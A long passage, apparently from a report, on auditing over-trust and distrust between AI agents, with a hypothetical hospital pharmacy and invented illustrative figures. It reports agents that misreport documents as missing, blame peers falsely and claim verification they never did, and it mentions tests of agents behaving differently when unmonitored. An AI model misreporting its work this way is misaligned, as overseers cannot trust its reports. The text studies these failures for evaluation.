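Handoffs become harder when each agent has its own principal and private files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs of such systems in 488 scenarios and sorts the failures into 20 types. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each worked in an isolated environment but could look up the others in a directory and message them.

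Of the 488 scenarios, 374 were cooperative, meaning the agents shared a goal and had no reason to deceive. These scenarios come closest to showing agents that act in good faith. They covered legal work, customer records, risk management, and a growing team that answered data requests.

Lead agents often submitted the final document before a peer had replied. In one legal case, the specialist that held a key expert report was still assessing it when the lead filed, and the specialist's message then failed to arrive. The document still scored 0.95 out of 1. Early submission became more common as teams grew, because larger teams had more requests outstanding at once.

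Other leads declared a document missing when a peer had it. One lead wrote in a report on building rules that nobody had supplied the relevant regulations, although the only other agent had them and the lead never asked. In a sales case, the lead blamed the marketing agent for not issuing a record that the lead had never requested. A human who reads that a document was not provided would probably stop looking for it.

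Some agents kept asking a peer for something after the peer had replied that the item was unavailable. In the growing team, this sometimes led to endless rounds of questions and no result. The agent may have distrusted the answer or failed to take it in. To prevent such loops, the pharmacy could have the agent escalate after two requests. The agent should write "no reply from the record agent after two requests" rather than "record unavailable", so that the pharmacist knows where to look.

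Finally, some records no longer showed which instruction had authorised an action. By contrast, one legal agent stated exactly which documents it had obtained from which colleague, and its work scored 0.98.

An agent could also receive information and fail to pass it on. In another sales case, a legal agent sent the coordinator an approval with conditions, including a 7% cap on price increases at renewal. The coordinator never forwarded the approval to the agent that managed the customer's record, so the final entry omitted the conditions.

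There is little sign that distrust caused these failures. Whether a lead contacted its peers depended heavily on whether the task named the documents they held. In 46 legal runs, leads using OpenAI's Codex software sent no messages and never mentioned the other agents, which suggests they overlooked their peers rather than distrusted them.

### Claims that nobody checked

Shekkizhar and colleagues, however, found no agent in any of their runs that fetched a document again or went back to a source to test a peer's factual claim, which is their most important finding for this subject. Agents occasionally repeated a calculation, but they verified facts only when the system's rules forced them to.

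In one case, every agent could browse the web. The coordinator filed a correct answer based on text its peers had quoted, and noted "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. In another case, the one agent with web access wrongly concluded that it had none, because its usual browsing tool was blocked and it never tried another route. Its team accepted this and failed. Agents sometimes also treated several such reports as independent confirmation, even though the reports could share the same mistake.

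This is strong evidence of over-trust. An agent can be right to accept any particular claim, and some claims concerned private files that it couldn't open. But across so many runs that included false claims, calibrated agents would have made at least occasional spot-checks, and these agents made none. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless its rules enforce checks.

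The finding has limits. Automated tagging identified most of the events and people confirmed the important ones, so the tagging may have missed some checks. Shekkizhar and colleagues also claim to show only which failures occur, not how often. Their definition of a check is narrower than the one recommended for the pharmacy's logs, which also counts asking a peer to repeat itself. Under the broader definition, the endless questions in the growing team would look like excessive checking.

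It still conflicts with the experiments in which models paid for needless checks, possibly because those experiments listed checking as an available action, whereas these agents had to think of it themselves. If so, the same model could check too much when its instructions mention checking and not at all when they don't. If a pharmacy responded to a few needless checks by telling its agents to trust each other more, they might stop checking altogether.

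### Asking a question at the point of transfer

Instead of redoing the work or accepting the note, the day copy can ask, "Which kidney test did you use?" Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a system that asks such questions. A small separate model reads each message passed from one agent to the next and decides whether to ask a question, how to word it, and which agent to ask.

To find out what goes wrong, Lin and colleagues examined 824 logs and sorted the errors in messages between agents into four types:

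- In 36.8%, the message contained a wrong value or a damaged format.
- In 29.1%, it left out something the next agent needed.
- In 27.3%, the agents used the same word for different things, or different words for the same thing.
- In 6.8%, the next agent lacked the skill for the job.

The small model was trained first on examples from a stronger one, then with rewards that favoured correct final answers and penalised frequent questions and questions that needed a follow-up.

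Adding AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems raised their average scores on mathematics, general knowledge and programming tests by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Using GPT-5 to ask the questions raised scores slightly more, by 4.4 to 4.7 points, but took more time and money. On one mathematics test, AgentAsk added 8% to the running time and 5% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% and 34%.

The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so newer agents may gain less. The tests also had clear answers and didn't involve responsibility for a patient. Lin and colleagues report that one question resolved 82.5% of omissions and 75.4% of wrong or damaged values. But they counted an error as resolved if no second question was needed, which doesn't show that the answer was right.

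Asking the sender works best when the sender knows the answer. For example, the night copy can say that it used last week's kidney test. But if a nurse entered the patient's weight wrongly, the night copy will only repeat the wrong number, so the day copy has to ask the ward to weigh the patient again.

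## Showing that distrust caused the failure

A log that lists only messages and orders cannot show why the order agent ordered the 08:00 dose after the record agent wrote "08:00 gentamicin given". The order agent may have doubted the message, or it may have read its instructions as telling it to order every scheduled dose. The network may also have delivered the message late, or the software may have cut it from a full context window (the text a model can take in at once).

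If the cause is distrust, the order agent's action should depend on who sent the message. The same words should lead to fewer repeated doses when they come from a source the order agent has more reason to believe. Most other causes leave different signs, which an auditor can look for in a fuller log or by rerunning the case from a saved copy with one thing changed:

| Rival cause | Observation that points to it and away from distrust |
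|---|---|
| Lost or late message | The text the model received before it acted doesn't contain the message. |
| Full context window | The message arrived, but the software had cut it by the time the agent acted. Restoring it stops the repeat. |
| Losing track of the peer's work | A reminder to reread the 08:00 message stops the repeat. |
| Misread instruction | Clearer instructions that say nothing new about peers stop the repeat. |
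| Misunderstood claim | The same peer makes the same claim in plainer words, and the repeat stops. |
| Failed output | A peer that seems to withhold a fact actually sent a blank message or an error. |
| Overlapping assignments | The plan gave both agents the same step before either sent a message. |
| General habit of rechecking | The agent repeats its own finished steps as often as its peer's. |
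| Conflicting goals | The agent still delays the order when it can see the fact for itself. |

The reminder should not repeat the claim, because hearing a claim twice might also make it more convincing.

A failure can also need two causes at once. Suppose the order agent repeats a dose only when its notes are long and mention an old error by the record agent. Either shortening the notes or removing the old error from them would prevent the repeat. An auditor who tested the two changes separately could attribute all the failures to each cause, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

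### What failure taxonomies can show

Several research groups have sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into types, and an auditor might hope to infer a failure's cause from its type. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy that much later work uses. With six expert annotators, they studied seven systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification.

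The experts' labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automatic labeller running OpenAI's o1 model matched the experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that about 74% of its labels would have matched by chance, mainly because any given label doesn't apply to most runs.

Several MAST failure types relate to distrust, such as repeating a finished step, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and checking too little. But Cemri and colleagues note that the same visible behaviour can have different root causes. The label "ignored input", for example, fits two explanations. *ToMAS* (2026) treats misalignment between agents as a failure to keep track of what others know, do or intend, while under the CooperBench hypothesis, some messages would be ignored because the recipient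 demands evidence.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked more closely at what agents say to each other. They had groups of mostly small open models discuss questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming, and collected 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. A model summarised each discussion and proposed descriptions of what went wrong. Software and other models then grouped these descriptions into categories, which the researchers tidied by hand.

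To test the categories, three people independently described the errors in each of 200 discussions without seeing the taxonomy. About 93% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels. When the annotators saw the taxonomy, their labels overlapped by 82% for the broad categories and 73% for the detailed ones. The automatic labels scored 0.91 and 0.84 against the agreed human labels, where 1 means no missing or extra labels.

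These labels touch most directly on trust:

| Label | Share of failed discussions | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 59.6% | Over-trust, or a shared mistake |
| Correction ignored or only weakly adopted | 21.7% | Distrust of the corrector, over-trust in the majority, or inattention |
| Useful warning, test result or correction not used | 15.4% | The same |
| Tool result or evidence ignored or not shared | 9.3% | Distrust, poor tracking, or a missed message |
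| Poor information sharing | 0.9% | Distrust, or not knowing what others need |

The most common label describes something closer to over-trust than to distrust. These agents automatically saw each other's answers and explanations from the second round on, so the low figure for poor sharing doesn't show that withholding is rare elsewhere.

An agent may fail to answer because of a software fault. At least one agent gave no definite answer in 46% of the discussions, and about 37% of these non-answers were blank. Pitre and colleagues think the blanks may come from faults in generating or formatting the text. An auditor who counted them as withheld information could mistake such a fault for distrust.

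Finding an error in a failed run doesn't show that the error caused the failure either. Of 500 discussions that ended correctly, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed discussions, whereas early agreement appeared in 20% of the successful ones and 71% of the failed ones. Communication errors were more common in successful discussions (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%). Pitre and colleagues attribute this mostly to the instructions for the labelling model. For successful discussions, it had to list every error without being given the outcome, so it picked up minor problems that the procedure for failed discussions missed. An auditor should use the same labelling instructions for successful and failed runs and hide the outcome from the labeller in both.

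Labels that come closer to naming a cause may also be less reliable. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had established shared facts before building on them, and their kappa was only 0.398. The tasks and the type of kappa differ from those in MAST, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, an auditor who adds a label for "distrust" should measure how often two people agree on it before counting cases.

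Comparing how often a label appears in two systems can mislead too. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) notes that several MAST types can occur only if agents communicate. Ignored input is one of them, so a pharmacy whose agents started exchanging more messages would probably see more of it even if trust stayed the same. On software tasks in the same paper, ignored input was a substantial problem when the system, rather than the agent, chose the moment to consult a stronger model. The agents may have doubted the advice, or it may have arrived when they had no use for it.

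Pitre and colleagues themselves advise against treating their labels as causal explanations. An auditor can use a label to choose which cases to test.

### Whether written reasoning shows the motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the order agent writes "the record agent was wrong about a dose last month, so I'll order this one myself", distrust is an obvious explanation for the failure, but the written reasoning may not be enough to prove it.

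But an agent's reasoning may not match its actions. Cemri and colleagues classify this mismatch as a separate type of failure, and it made up 13.2% of the failures they recorded. As described earlier, some agents question a result in their reasoning and then rely on it anyway. Agents' stated confidence is no better as evidence. In Pitre and colleagues' discussions, it rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale when the group ended up wrong, and by only about 6 when the group was right.

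The absence of stated doubt also proves little. An order agent might repeat doses more often when its notes include the record agent's old error, even if it never mentions that error.

Written reasoning is still useful for forming a hypothesis and choosing what to test. The auditor could have someone who doesn't know the outcomes sort the cases by whether the order agent expressed doubt about its peer, then rerun every case with the old error removed from the notes. The reasoning was informative if repeated doses decrease mainly in the cases with expressed doubt, but not if they decrease equally in both groups or in neither. Where the software allows it, the auditor can also delete the doubtful sentence and let the agent continue from there. If the agent still repeats the dose, that sentence probably didn't lead to the action.

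### Experiments that change trust

The best evidence comes from changing how much an agent trusts its peer, holding everything else constant, and checking whether the failures change. But any change to trust also affects something else. The four experiments below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

**Removing a warning about hostile peers** is the easiest test, since it only requires deleting a sentence from the prompt. But a warning can also make the task harder, as in the number game described earlier, and it may make agents more careful about everything they read. That game compared a warning with a reassurance, so the auditor should add a third prompt with a neutral sentence of the same length.

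**Attributing the same message to sources with different ratings.** The order agent receives "08:00 gentamicin given" in every run. In half the runs, its notes show that the sender made no errors in 500 claims, and in the other half they show 15 errors. Because the message is the same, a lost message or unclear wording can't explain a difference in repeated doses between the two halves. The rating may still affect how closely the agent reads, or suggest to the agent that it is being tested. If the number of repeated doses doesn't differ, the agent may have ignored the ratings, as Zhou and colleagues' models largely did. The auditor should therefore first confirm that the ratings change how often the agent checks.

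This experiment shows that trust affects what the agent does, but not that the agent is too cautious, because an agent is often right to treat two sources differently.

One test is to tell the order agent its peer's true error rate. If the agent repeats fewer doses because it learns that one in 500 of the peer's reports is wrong, its earlier caution rested at least partly on a mistaken belief. But the number also draws attention to possible errors, and the agent must work out how to use it, which Chu and Huang's models did with mixed results. If the repeats continue, the agent may believe the figure and use it badly. Adding "so accept these reports without checking" would probably stop the repeats, but that would test whether the agent obeys instructions.

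**A scripted reliable peer** can take the record agent's place and always send the right facts on time. The auditor can then run the whole job and count double doses. The swap alone changes too much to isolate the effect of distrust, because a script also writes more clearly than a model, answers faster and never asks questions. The test is the strongest of the four when every run uses the same script and only the peer's track record in the order agent's notes differs, because the messages are then identical in accuracy, wording and timing, and the auditor is measuring the harm directly.

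A scripted record agent can't react to being doubted, so this experiment would miss any harm caused by a real one going silent after too many queries. To test for this reaction, the auditor can script the order agent instead, have it query everything, and see whether the real record agent sends less.

Suppose the auditor runs the scripted test with three versions of the source and gets these invented results:

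| Source of "08:00 gentamicin given" | Doses repeated |
|---|---|
| Charting system | 5% |
| Record agent, no errors in 500 claims | 8% |
| Record agent, 15 errors in 500 claims | 14% |

The order agent repeats 5% of doses even when the report comes straight from the charting system, so distrust of the record agent can't explain those repeats. Distrust accounts for three of every eight repeats when the record agent has a clean record, and nine of every 14 when it has 15 errors on its record. Both shares are residual distrust, because asking the pharmacist about such a report is only worthwhile once the error rate reaches 5%, and ordering a second dose would take a far higher rate. An error rate of 3% justifies neither.

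Adding receipts could reduce double doses even if distrust had caused none of them. A receipt makes checking faster and more accurate, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would check more and make fewer mistakes. To isolate the effect of trust, the auditor would have to make looking up the receipt as slow and error-prone as asking the pharmacist.

Pitre and colleagues compared setups that answered the same questions and differed in one feature. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Adding a supervisor or assigning roles made no detectable difference to the overall failure rate. They didn't vary trust, but the size of the retrieval effect is a reason not to credit trust with improvements that came from better access to facts.

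### How many runs it takes

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the number game to see whether valid agreement really falls from 75.4% to 59.1% with a warning. The usual standard is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of runs needed with each prompt is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

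Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With 0.754 and 0.591:

n = 7.84 × (0.185 + 0.242) / 0.163² ≈ 126

A slightly more exact formula gives 129, so the researcher needs about 130 runs with each prompt, or 260 in total. With 75 runs per prompt, the researcher would have about a 58% chance of detecting the difference.

The number of runs needed rises quickly as the effect shrinks. If the reassurance caused half of the 16-point difference, a test of the warning alone would have to detect a fall of about eight points, which would take roughly 550 runs per prompt.

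Rare failures are much harder to study. If a failure occurs at a low rate p, showing that a change halves that rate takes about 47 / p runs in each group. The pharmacy repeats 0.5% of doses, so it would need about 9,400 orders with the change and 9,400 without it. At 4,000 orders a month, that takes nearly five months. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 orders, each group would need about 470,000 orders.

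A small test that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. If the order agent repeats no doses in 130 runs, its true rate of repeated doses could still be as high as about 2.3%, more than four times the pharmacy's current rate.

The failure can happen only when an order involves a report of a completed dose. Most orders don't, so the auditor can learn more from each run by simulating only those that do. It also helps to measure a more common step toward harm, such as how often the order agent acts against a peer's report, but the auditor then has to establish separately how often that step leads to a double dose.

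The auditor can also rerun the decisions that went wrong, but each needs reruns without any change as well, because models often act differently from one run to the next. Suppose the auditor takes 12 double doses from the log, removes the old error from the notes, and reruns each decision 20 times. If the order agent repeats the dose in 10% of these reruns and in 40% of reruns with the original notes, the change lowered the rate from 40% to 10%. Most of the drop from the original 100% would have happened anyway. The reruns also cover only 12 cases, so the auditor shouldn't treat them as 240 independent observations.

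### Subtracting ordinary coordination overhead

Working in a team takes extra effort even when the agents trust each other perfectly, because they have to divide the work, exchange messages and combine the results. An auditor who attributed all of this effort to distrust would greatly overstate how much distrust adds.

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT measured this overhead in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. In independent teams, the agents never communicate and software joins their answers. In decentralised teams the agents debate, in centralised teams one agent directs the others, and hybrid teams combine debate with a directing agent. The current version of the paper has 260 experiments on six sets of tasks; The Decoder reported on an earlier version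 with 180.

| Arrangement | Average turns | Overhead | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0.48 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 0.50 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 0.41 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.46 |

The overhead figures match the increase in turns (rounds of reasoning and response) over a single agent. Redundancy, which measures overlap between the agents' work, was 0.48 in independent teams, almost as high as in teams that debated. The independent agents received no messages they could have distrusted, so much duplicated work can arise just because several agents tackle the same task.

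In a planning game based on Minecraft, for example, a single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and had another check the inventory, which everyone could already see. In a log, the inventory check would look like needless caution, but the agent was following the plan. Every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent on this game. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent.

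However, an auditor can't simply deduct 285% from a centralised team's running time. Kim and colleagues use one overhead figure per arrangement for all six sets of tasks, so the figure doesn't estimate the overhead of any particular job. They also define redundancy in two ways, as similarity between the agents' outputs and as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. Under the first definition, two agents that agree would count as redundant even if neither repeated an action. The models are also old by now; the newest include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

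The auditor needs to compare the team with the same team, dividing the work the same way, but with calibrated trust. Replacing the team with a single agent would remove the ordinary overhead along with the distrust. In a test copy of the pharmacy, software could use the threshold to decide which claims to check, add random spot-checks, and have the order agent accept the rest. Taking these decisions away from the order agent may simplify its work in other ways, so the auditor should also run a version in which software makes the same choices the order agent normally makes.

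The *excess rate* is the failure rate in the actual deployment minus the rate in this calibrated comparison. In the earlier example, the pharmacy repeated 12 doses in 4,000 orders after the record agent had reported them as given. If the test copy repeats five per 4,000 with calibrated trust, the excess rate is seven per 4,000, or 0.175%. Confirming a difference that small takes about 10,900 simulated orders in each version.

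## Estimating the total cost in a deployment

An excess rate covers one kind of failure. Before a pharmacy changes its agents' instructions, it needs to know whether their caution does more harm than good overall. To find out, the auditor compares two versions, or *arms*, of the deployment. The deployed arm runs as it does now. In the comparison arm, the software tells each agent how often its peers' claims are really wrong. The auditor counts the failures in both arms, weights each type by its expected harm, and subtracts the harm that the extra caution prevented:

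net cost = sum over failure types of (weight × excess rate) − weight of a wrong claim × additional wrong claims accepted in the comparison arm

A positive result means the extra caution does more harm than it prevents. Without subtracting the harm prevented, any caution would look bad, even when it prevents harm, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's checks did in Chen's escape-room game.

### What to log

The auditor first writes down what counts as each failure, using the definitions in the earlier sections. The logs then need six kinds of record:

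| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | Sender, recipient, exact wording, type of claim, source the sender used |
| Check | Who checked which claim, how, how long it took, the result |
| Wait | Start, what the agent needs, who can supply it, deadline, end |
| Change or reversal | What the agent changed, the version it had read, the request behind it, any earlier action it undid |
| Escalation | Who noticed the danger and when, who received the warning, when they opened it, what they decided |
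| Handoff | The record sent, what the receiver accepted or redid, who is now responsible |

Every entry also needs the time, the order number, the arm, the model version and an identifier for the agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish running copies of an agent, because two copies of the order agent would otherwise look like one. It also recommends logging what each agent inferred from a message alongside the message. This helps an auditor find where a misunderstanding began.

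Reid and colleagues suggest testing the logs by giving reviewers a sample of finished jobs and asking them to reconstruct what happened. If the reviewers can't tell whether the order agent had seen a warning before it acted, the log is incomplete.

The auditor can't tell from the logs alone how many wrong claims an agent accepted. Checking more claims uncovers more errors, so the arm with more checking can appear to contain more of them. The auditor should have people review equal-sized random samples of claims from both arms, or use simulated patients, for whom the auditor knows every error in advance.

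### Choosing the comparison

Agents told the true error rates may not use them well, as Chu and Huang's results showed, so the auditor should confirm that checking in the comparison arm is close to the justified level. If the order agent still checks a quarter of the allergy claims when it should spot-check one in twenty, the comparison arm contains residual distrust too, and the estimate will be too low. In that case, the auditor can have software select which claims to check.

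The two arms may differ both in how many checks they make and in which claims they check. A third arm can separate these effects. Krishnamaneni compared checking rules at the same expected number of checks, so any difference in errors came from which claims were checked. The pharmacy could likewise run an arm that makes as many checks as the deployed one but uses software to choose the claims most worth checking. If this arm does nearly as well as the comparison arm, the pharmacy can keep the same number of checks and change only which claims it checks.

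### Setting the weights

A weight is the average harm from one event of a given type, including events that cause no harm. One unit here equals 1,000 on the loss scale used in earlier sections. If a double dose causes 10 units of harm on average, and nurses stop seven in ten duplicate orders before the patient gets the second dose, a duplicate order has a weight of 3.

Pharmacists and doctors can set the weights by independently rating a sample of cases, without knowing which arm each case came from. They should do this before anyone sees the totals, because someone who chooses the weights afterwards can often determine the result. Where the raters disagree, the auditor should keep the full range of their ratings.

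A needless check can also delay an urgent antibiotic without causing any of the five failures. A pharmacy where this happens should add harmful delays as a sixth type.

### The pharmacy's estimate

Suppose each arm handles 10,000 orders, with these invented results:

| Event | Deployed | Comparison | Weight | Contribution | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact withheld or ignored | 12 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
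| Duplicate | 9 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 11 |
| Deadlock | 15 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Missed escalation | 4 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| Failed handoff | 10 | 8 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong claim accepted | 9 | 11 | 8 | −16 | 36 |
| Net cost | | | | 32 | 47 |

The first five rows add up to an excess of 48 units. The comparison arm accepted two more wrong claims, which reduces the excess by 16 units. This leaves a net harm of 32 units per 10,000 orders, about the same as three missed escalations.

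The formula leaves out 27 of the 50 failures because they also occur in the comparison arm. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agent teams in which every handoff loses some information, even though the model does not include distrust.

### How fragile the estimate is

For rare, independent events, the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. The counts of missed escalations, 4 and 3, differ by 1, with a standard error of √(4 + 3), or about 2.6. Multiplying by the weight of 10 gives a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 26, so we can't tell from the data whether distrust increased missed escalations.

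The net cost has a standard error of about 47 units and a 95% confidence interval of −61 to 125. Missed escalations and wrong claims, which are rare and carry heavy weights, account for almost 90% of the variance. If the comparison arm had missed seven dangers instead of three, the net cost would have been −8, and the auditor would have concluded that the extra caution was worthwhile.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a net cost of 32 units, the auditor would need about 171,000 orders in each arm. At 4,000 orders a month, filling each arm would take more than three and a half years.

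The weights matter as well. The next table keeps the counts fixed and changes only the weights:

| Weights | Excess | Harm prevented | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| Missed escalation: 0 | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Missed escalation: 30 | 68 | 16 | 52 |
| Wrong claim: 16 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| Wrong claim: 24 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| All failures halved, wrong claim doubled | 24 | 32 | −8 |

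Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of the result, so the raters only have to agree on how harmful the events are relative to each other. If the other weights stayed the same, the weight of a wrong claim would have to triple before the extra caution broke even. If the raters also halved the weight of the failures, raising the weight of a wrong claim to 12 would be enough.

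Some parts of the estimate are more reliable than the total. Deadlocks fell from 15 to 5, a drop of more than twice the standard error. The pharmacy could reorder the steps that cause deadlocks before it has a reliable net figure, provided the new order keeps every check that catches errors.

The estimate also applies only to peers that err about as often as they did during the test. In Chen's game, agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.79 coins with a reliable teammate, and those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.08. When the teammate failed in two games some distance apart, Gemini's agents averaged 1.86 and Sonnet's averaged 2.70. Chen concludes that no single trust policy is best in all conditions. The pharmacy should repeat its estimate after any change of model version or record system. Between estimates, it can monitor the logs for changes in who checks whom, as Chen suggests.

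### One incident with several failures

Suppose the record agent and the order agent deadlock over a suspect batch, so neither warns the pharmacist. The log contains a deadlock and a missed escalation, with a combined weight of 11, but the patients suffer only one injury. If the missed escalation's weight of 10 already covers that injury, adding 1 for the deadlock counts part of the harm twice.

The auditor should give all events from one chain the same incident number and count the incident once, under its most harmful failure. If three of the four missed escalations in the deployed arm and one of the three in the comparison arm began as deadlocks, the deadlock count falls from 15 to 12 in the deployed arm and from 5 to 4 in the comparison arm. The excess then falls from 48 units to 46, and the net cost from 32 to 30.

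The same mistake can occur on the other side of the formula. If the order agent repeats a dose because it believed a false report that the nurse hadn't given the first one, the auditor should count this only as a wrong claim accepted, not also as a duplicate.

This rule gives a usable total, but it doesn't show which failure caused the incident. Reid and colleagues point out that some harm has no decisive step because it arises from several actions that were each reasonable. An auditor who needs a more exact figure can have the raters score each incident's total harm, add up the scores in each arm, and use the failure types only to decide what to fix.

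### Rare disasters and near misses

An average weight works badly for very rare events. Suppose a death has a weight of 1,000 and the extra caution causes one death per 100,000 orders. That adds 100 units per 10,000 orders, three times the net cost in the example. Yet a 10,000-order arm has a 90% chance of containing no such death, and if one happens, it far outweighs every other row.

The auditor should therefore report possible deaths separately and estimate them from the steps that lead to them. Suppose five orders in every 10,000 contain a tenfold overdose, the pharmacist misses one in ten of these, and the nurse misses one in twenty of those. Then 0.025 overdoses per 10,000 orders reach a patient. If each counts as 1,000 units, the total is 25 units. But if the nurse relies on the same wrong patient weight as the pharmacist and misses everything the pharmacist missed, the total is 500.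 To estimate the effect of distrust, the auditor does this calculation for each arm and takes the difference.

An overdose that the nurse stops is a near miss. Near misses are useful because they are far more common than injuries and show which protections are working. But the weight for duplicates already includes orders that nurses stopped, so the auditor must not count these near misses again. The count also depends on someone reporting them, so if staff watch one arm more closely, that arm will seem more dangerous.

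### Rehearsals with planted problems

The auditor can measure rare failures faster by creating the situations in which they happen. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) argues for planting faults because many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

Suppose 30 dangers that need a warning arise in every 10,000 of the pharmacy's orders. The auditor plants 400 of these dangers in simulated orders for each arm. The deployed agents miss 52 (13%) and the comparison agents miss 40 (10%). Multiplying these rates by 30 gives 3.9 and 3.0 missed escalations per 10,000 orders. The difference of 0.9 is similar to before, but its standard error falls from 2.6 to about 0.7. With 2,000 planted dangers per arm and the same miss rates, the standard error would be about 0.3, small enough to show that the difference is real.

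This works only if the planted dangers resemble real ones and agents respond to them in the same way. Three rules from recent tests help make such a comparison fair:

- *SSCBench* (2026) plants a fault only in tasks that the same agent has first completed without it. Otherwise, an agent that can't do the task at all would appear to have been defeated by the fault.
- *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives every method the same tasks, the same schedule of faults and the same definition of success.
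- *SSCBench* reports separately any run in which the agent never used the affected fact. In the pharmacy, a planted allergy error tests nothing if the agent never has to rely on the allergy list.

The auditor must also control how often the faults appear. The test procedure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) plants a fault in 20% of tool and software calls by default. It allows up to three recovery attempts, which succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so about 2% of all calls fail for good. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent copes with broken tools, but if the pharmacy made 20% of the record agent's claims wrong, the order agent would be right to check every one, and the rehearsal would no longer measure residual distrust. The auditor should plant only a few errors in each run and wipe the agents' notes afterwards.

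Rehearsals can test the pharmacist too. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors and replayed near misses to the requests for approval, and comparing what people catch under the normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time. The comparison shows how much protection the checks provide when the queue is full. The planted requests take up the pharmacist's time, so the pharmacy should send them only when no urgent order is waiting.

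### Simulation and replay

The auditor can also compare the arms by rerunning logged decisions, changing only what the agent is told about its peer's error rate. This involves no patients and uses the same cases in both arms.

*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a system for testing agents with planted faults. Rerunning 36 scenarios with the same stored tool responses produced the same pass-or-fail results, and the paper concludes that a difference between two runs comes from the planted fault and not from noise. But 36 scenarios can't guarantee this for other agents, and two runs can both pass after taking different actions. The pharmacy should still replay each decision several times, including decisions that went well, because better-calibrated trust might turn some of them into errors.

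A log contains answers only to the questions an agent asked at the time. If the order agent originally placed an order immediately but in the replay asks the ward for the patient's weight, the log has no reply. The auditor can stop there and count the new question, or have a script or a person answer it, which makes the rest of the replay a simulation.

A simulation can follow a whole job and show deadlocks that develop over several messages, but its results depend on how realistic the invented patients, delays and errors are. Agents may also behave differently if they realise that the patients aren't real. To test for this, the auditor can run the same simulated orders twice, telling the agents in one run that it is a test and in the other that it is live. If the amount of checking differs between the runs, the simulation is a poor guide to the real pharmacy. Reid and colleagues describe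 a similar test of whether agents behave differently when they think they are unmonitored.

### When patients could be harmed

A live comparison arm would expose real patients to more wrong claims (two more per 10,000 orders in the example), but the deployed arm had 23 more failures of other kinds. Keeping the present level of caution can therefore also injure people, and the pharmacy shouldn't treat it as safe just because it is familiar.

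The pharmacy should still begin with replay and simulation. It can then let the comparison agents process copies of real orders without placing any, while the deployed agents do the actual work. This uses real cases at no direct risk to patients, but it can't show the later consequences of the comparison agents' choices, because only the deployed agents' choices are carried out.

If the pharmacy still needs a live test, it should start with claims that can do little harm, such as those about saline stock. For claims about patients, an ethics committee should review the plan, including whether patients have to consent. A pharmacist should review risky orders in both arms before anyone releases the drug, and someone outside the project should have the power to stop the test. The pharmacy should decide before the test begins what would stop it, because a team that expects its new instructions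 to help may explain away the first injuries.

These precautions make the test safer but change what it measures. If the pharmacist catches nearly every error, few patients will be injured in either arm, so the auditor will have to count the errors the pharmacist caught.

Adding a false allergy to a real patient's record, or removing a warning from it, is never justified, because the agents could act on the error before anyone intervenes.

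### Monitoring across organisations

Everything so far assumes that one organisation can see all the logs. Suppose the order agent and a wholesaler's agent are each waiting for the other's proof. Each organisation's log shows only its own agent waiting for an outsider, so neither log reveals the deadlock.

Reid and colleagues call this kind of gap a broken attribution chain. Their work, which Gradient Institute did for the Australian government, is the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. They recommend three foundations for organisations that share a set of rules: identifiers that link each agent to an accountable principal, a shared log that reveals tampering, and records that each organisation signs for its own agents. A signature commits the organisation to its account of an action, but doesn't prove that the action happened.

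Shared logs also need shared definitions. In one of their examples, two organisations use the same order form, but the buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March and the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. Similarly, if one hospital counts a repeated question as a check and another doesn't, their rates of checking aren't comparable.

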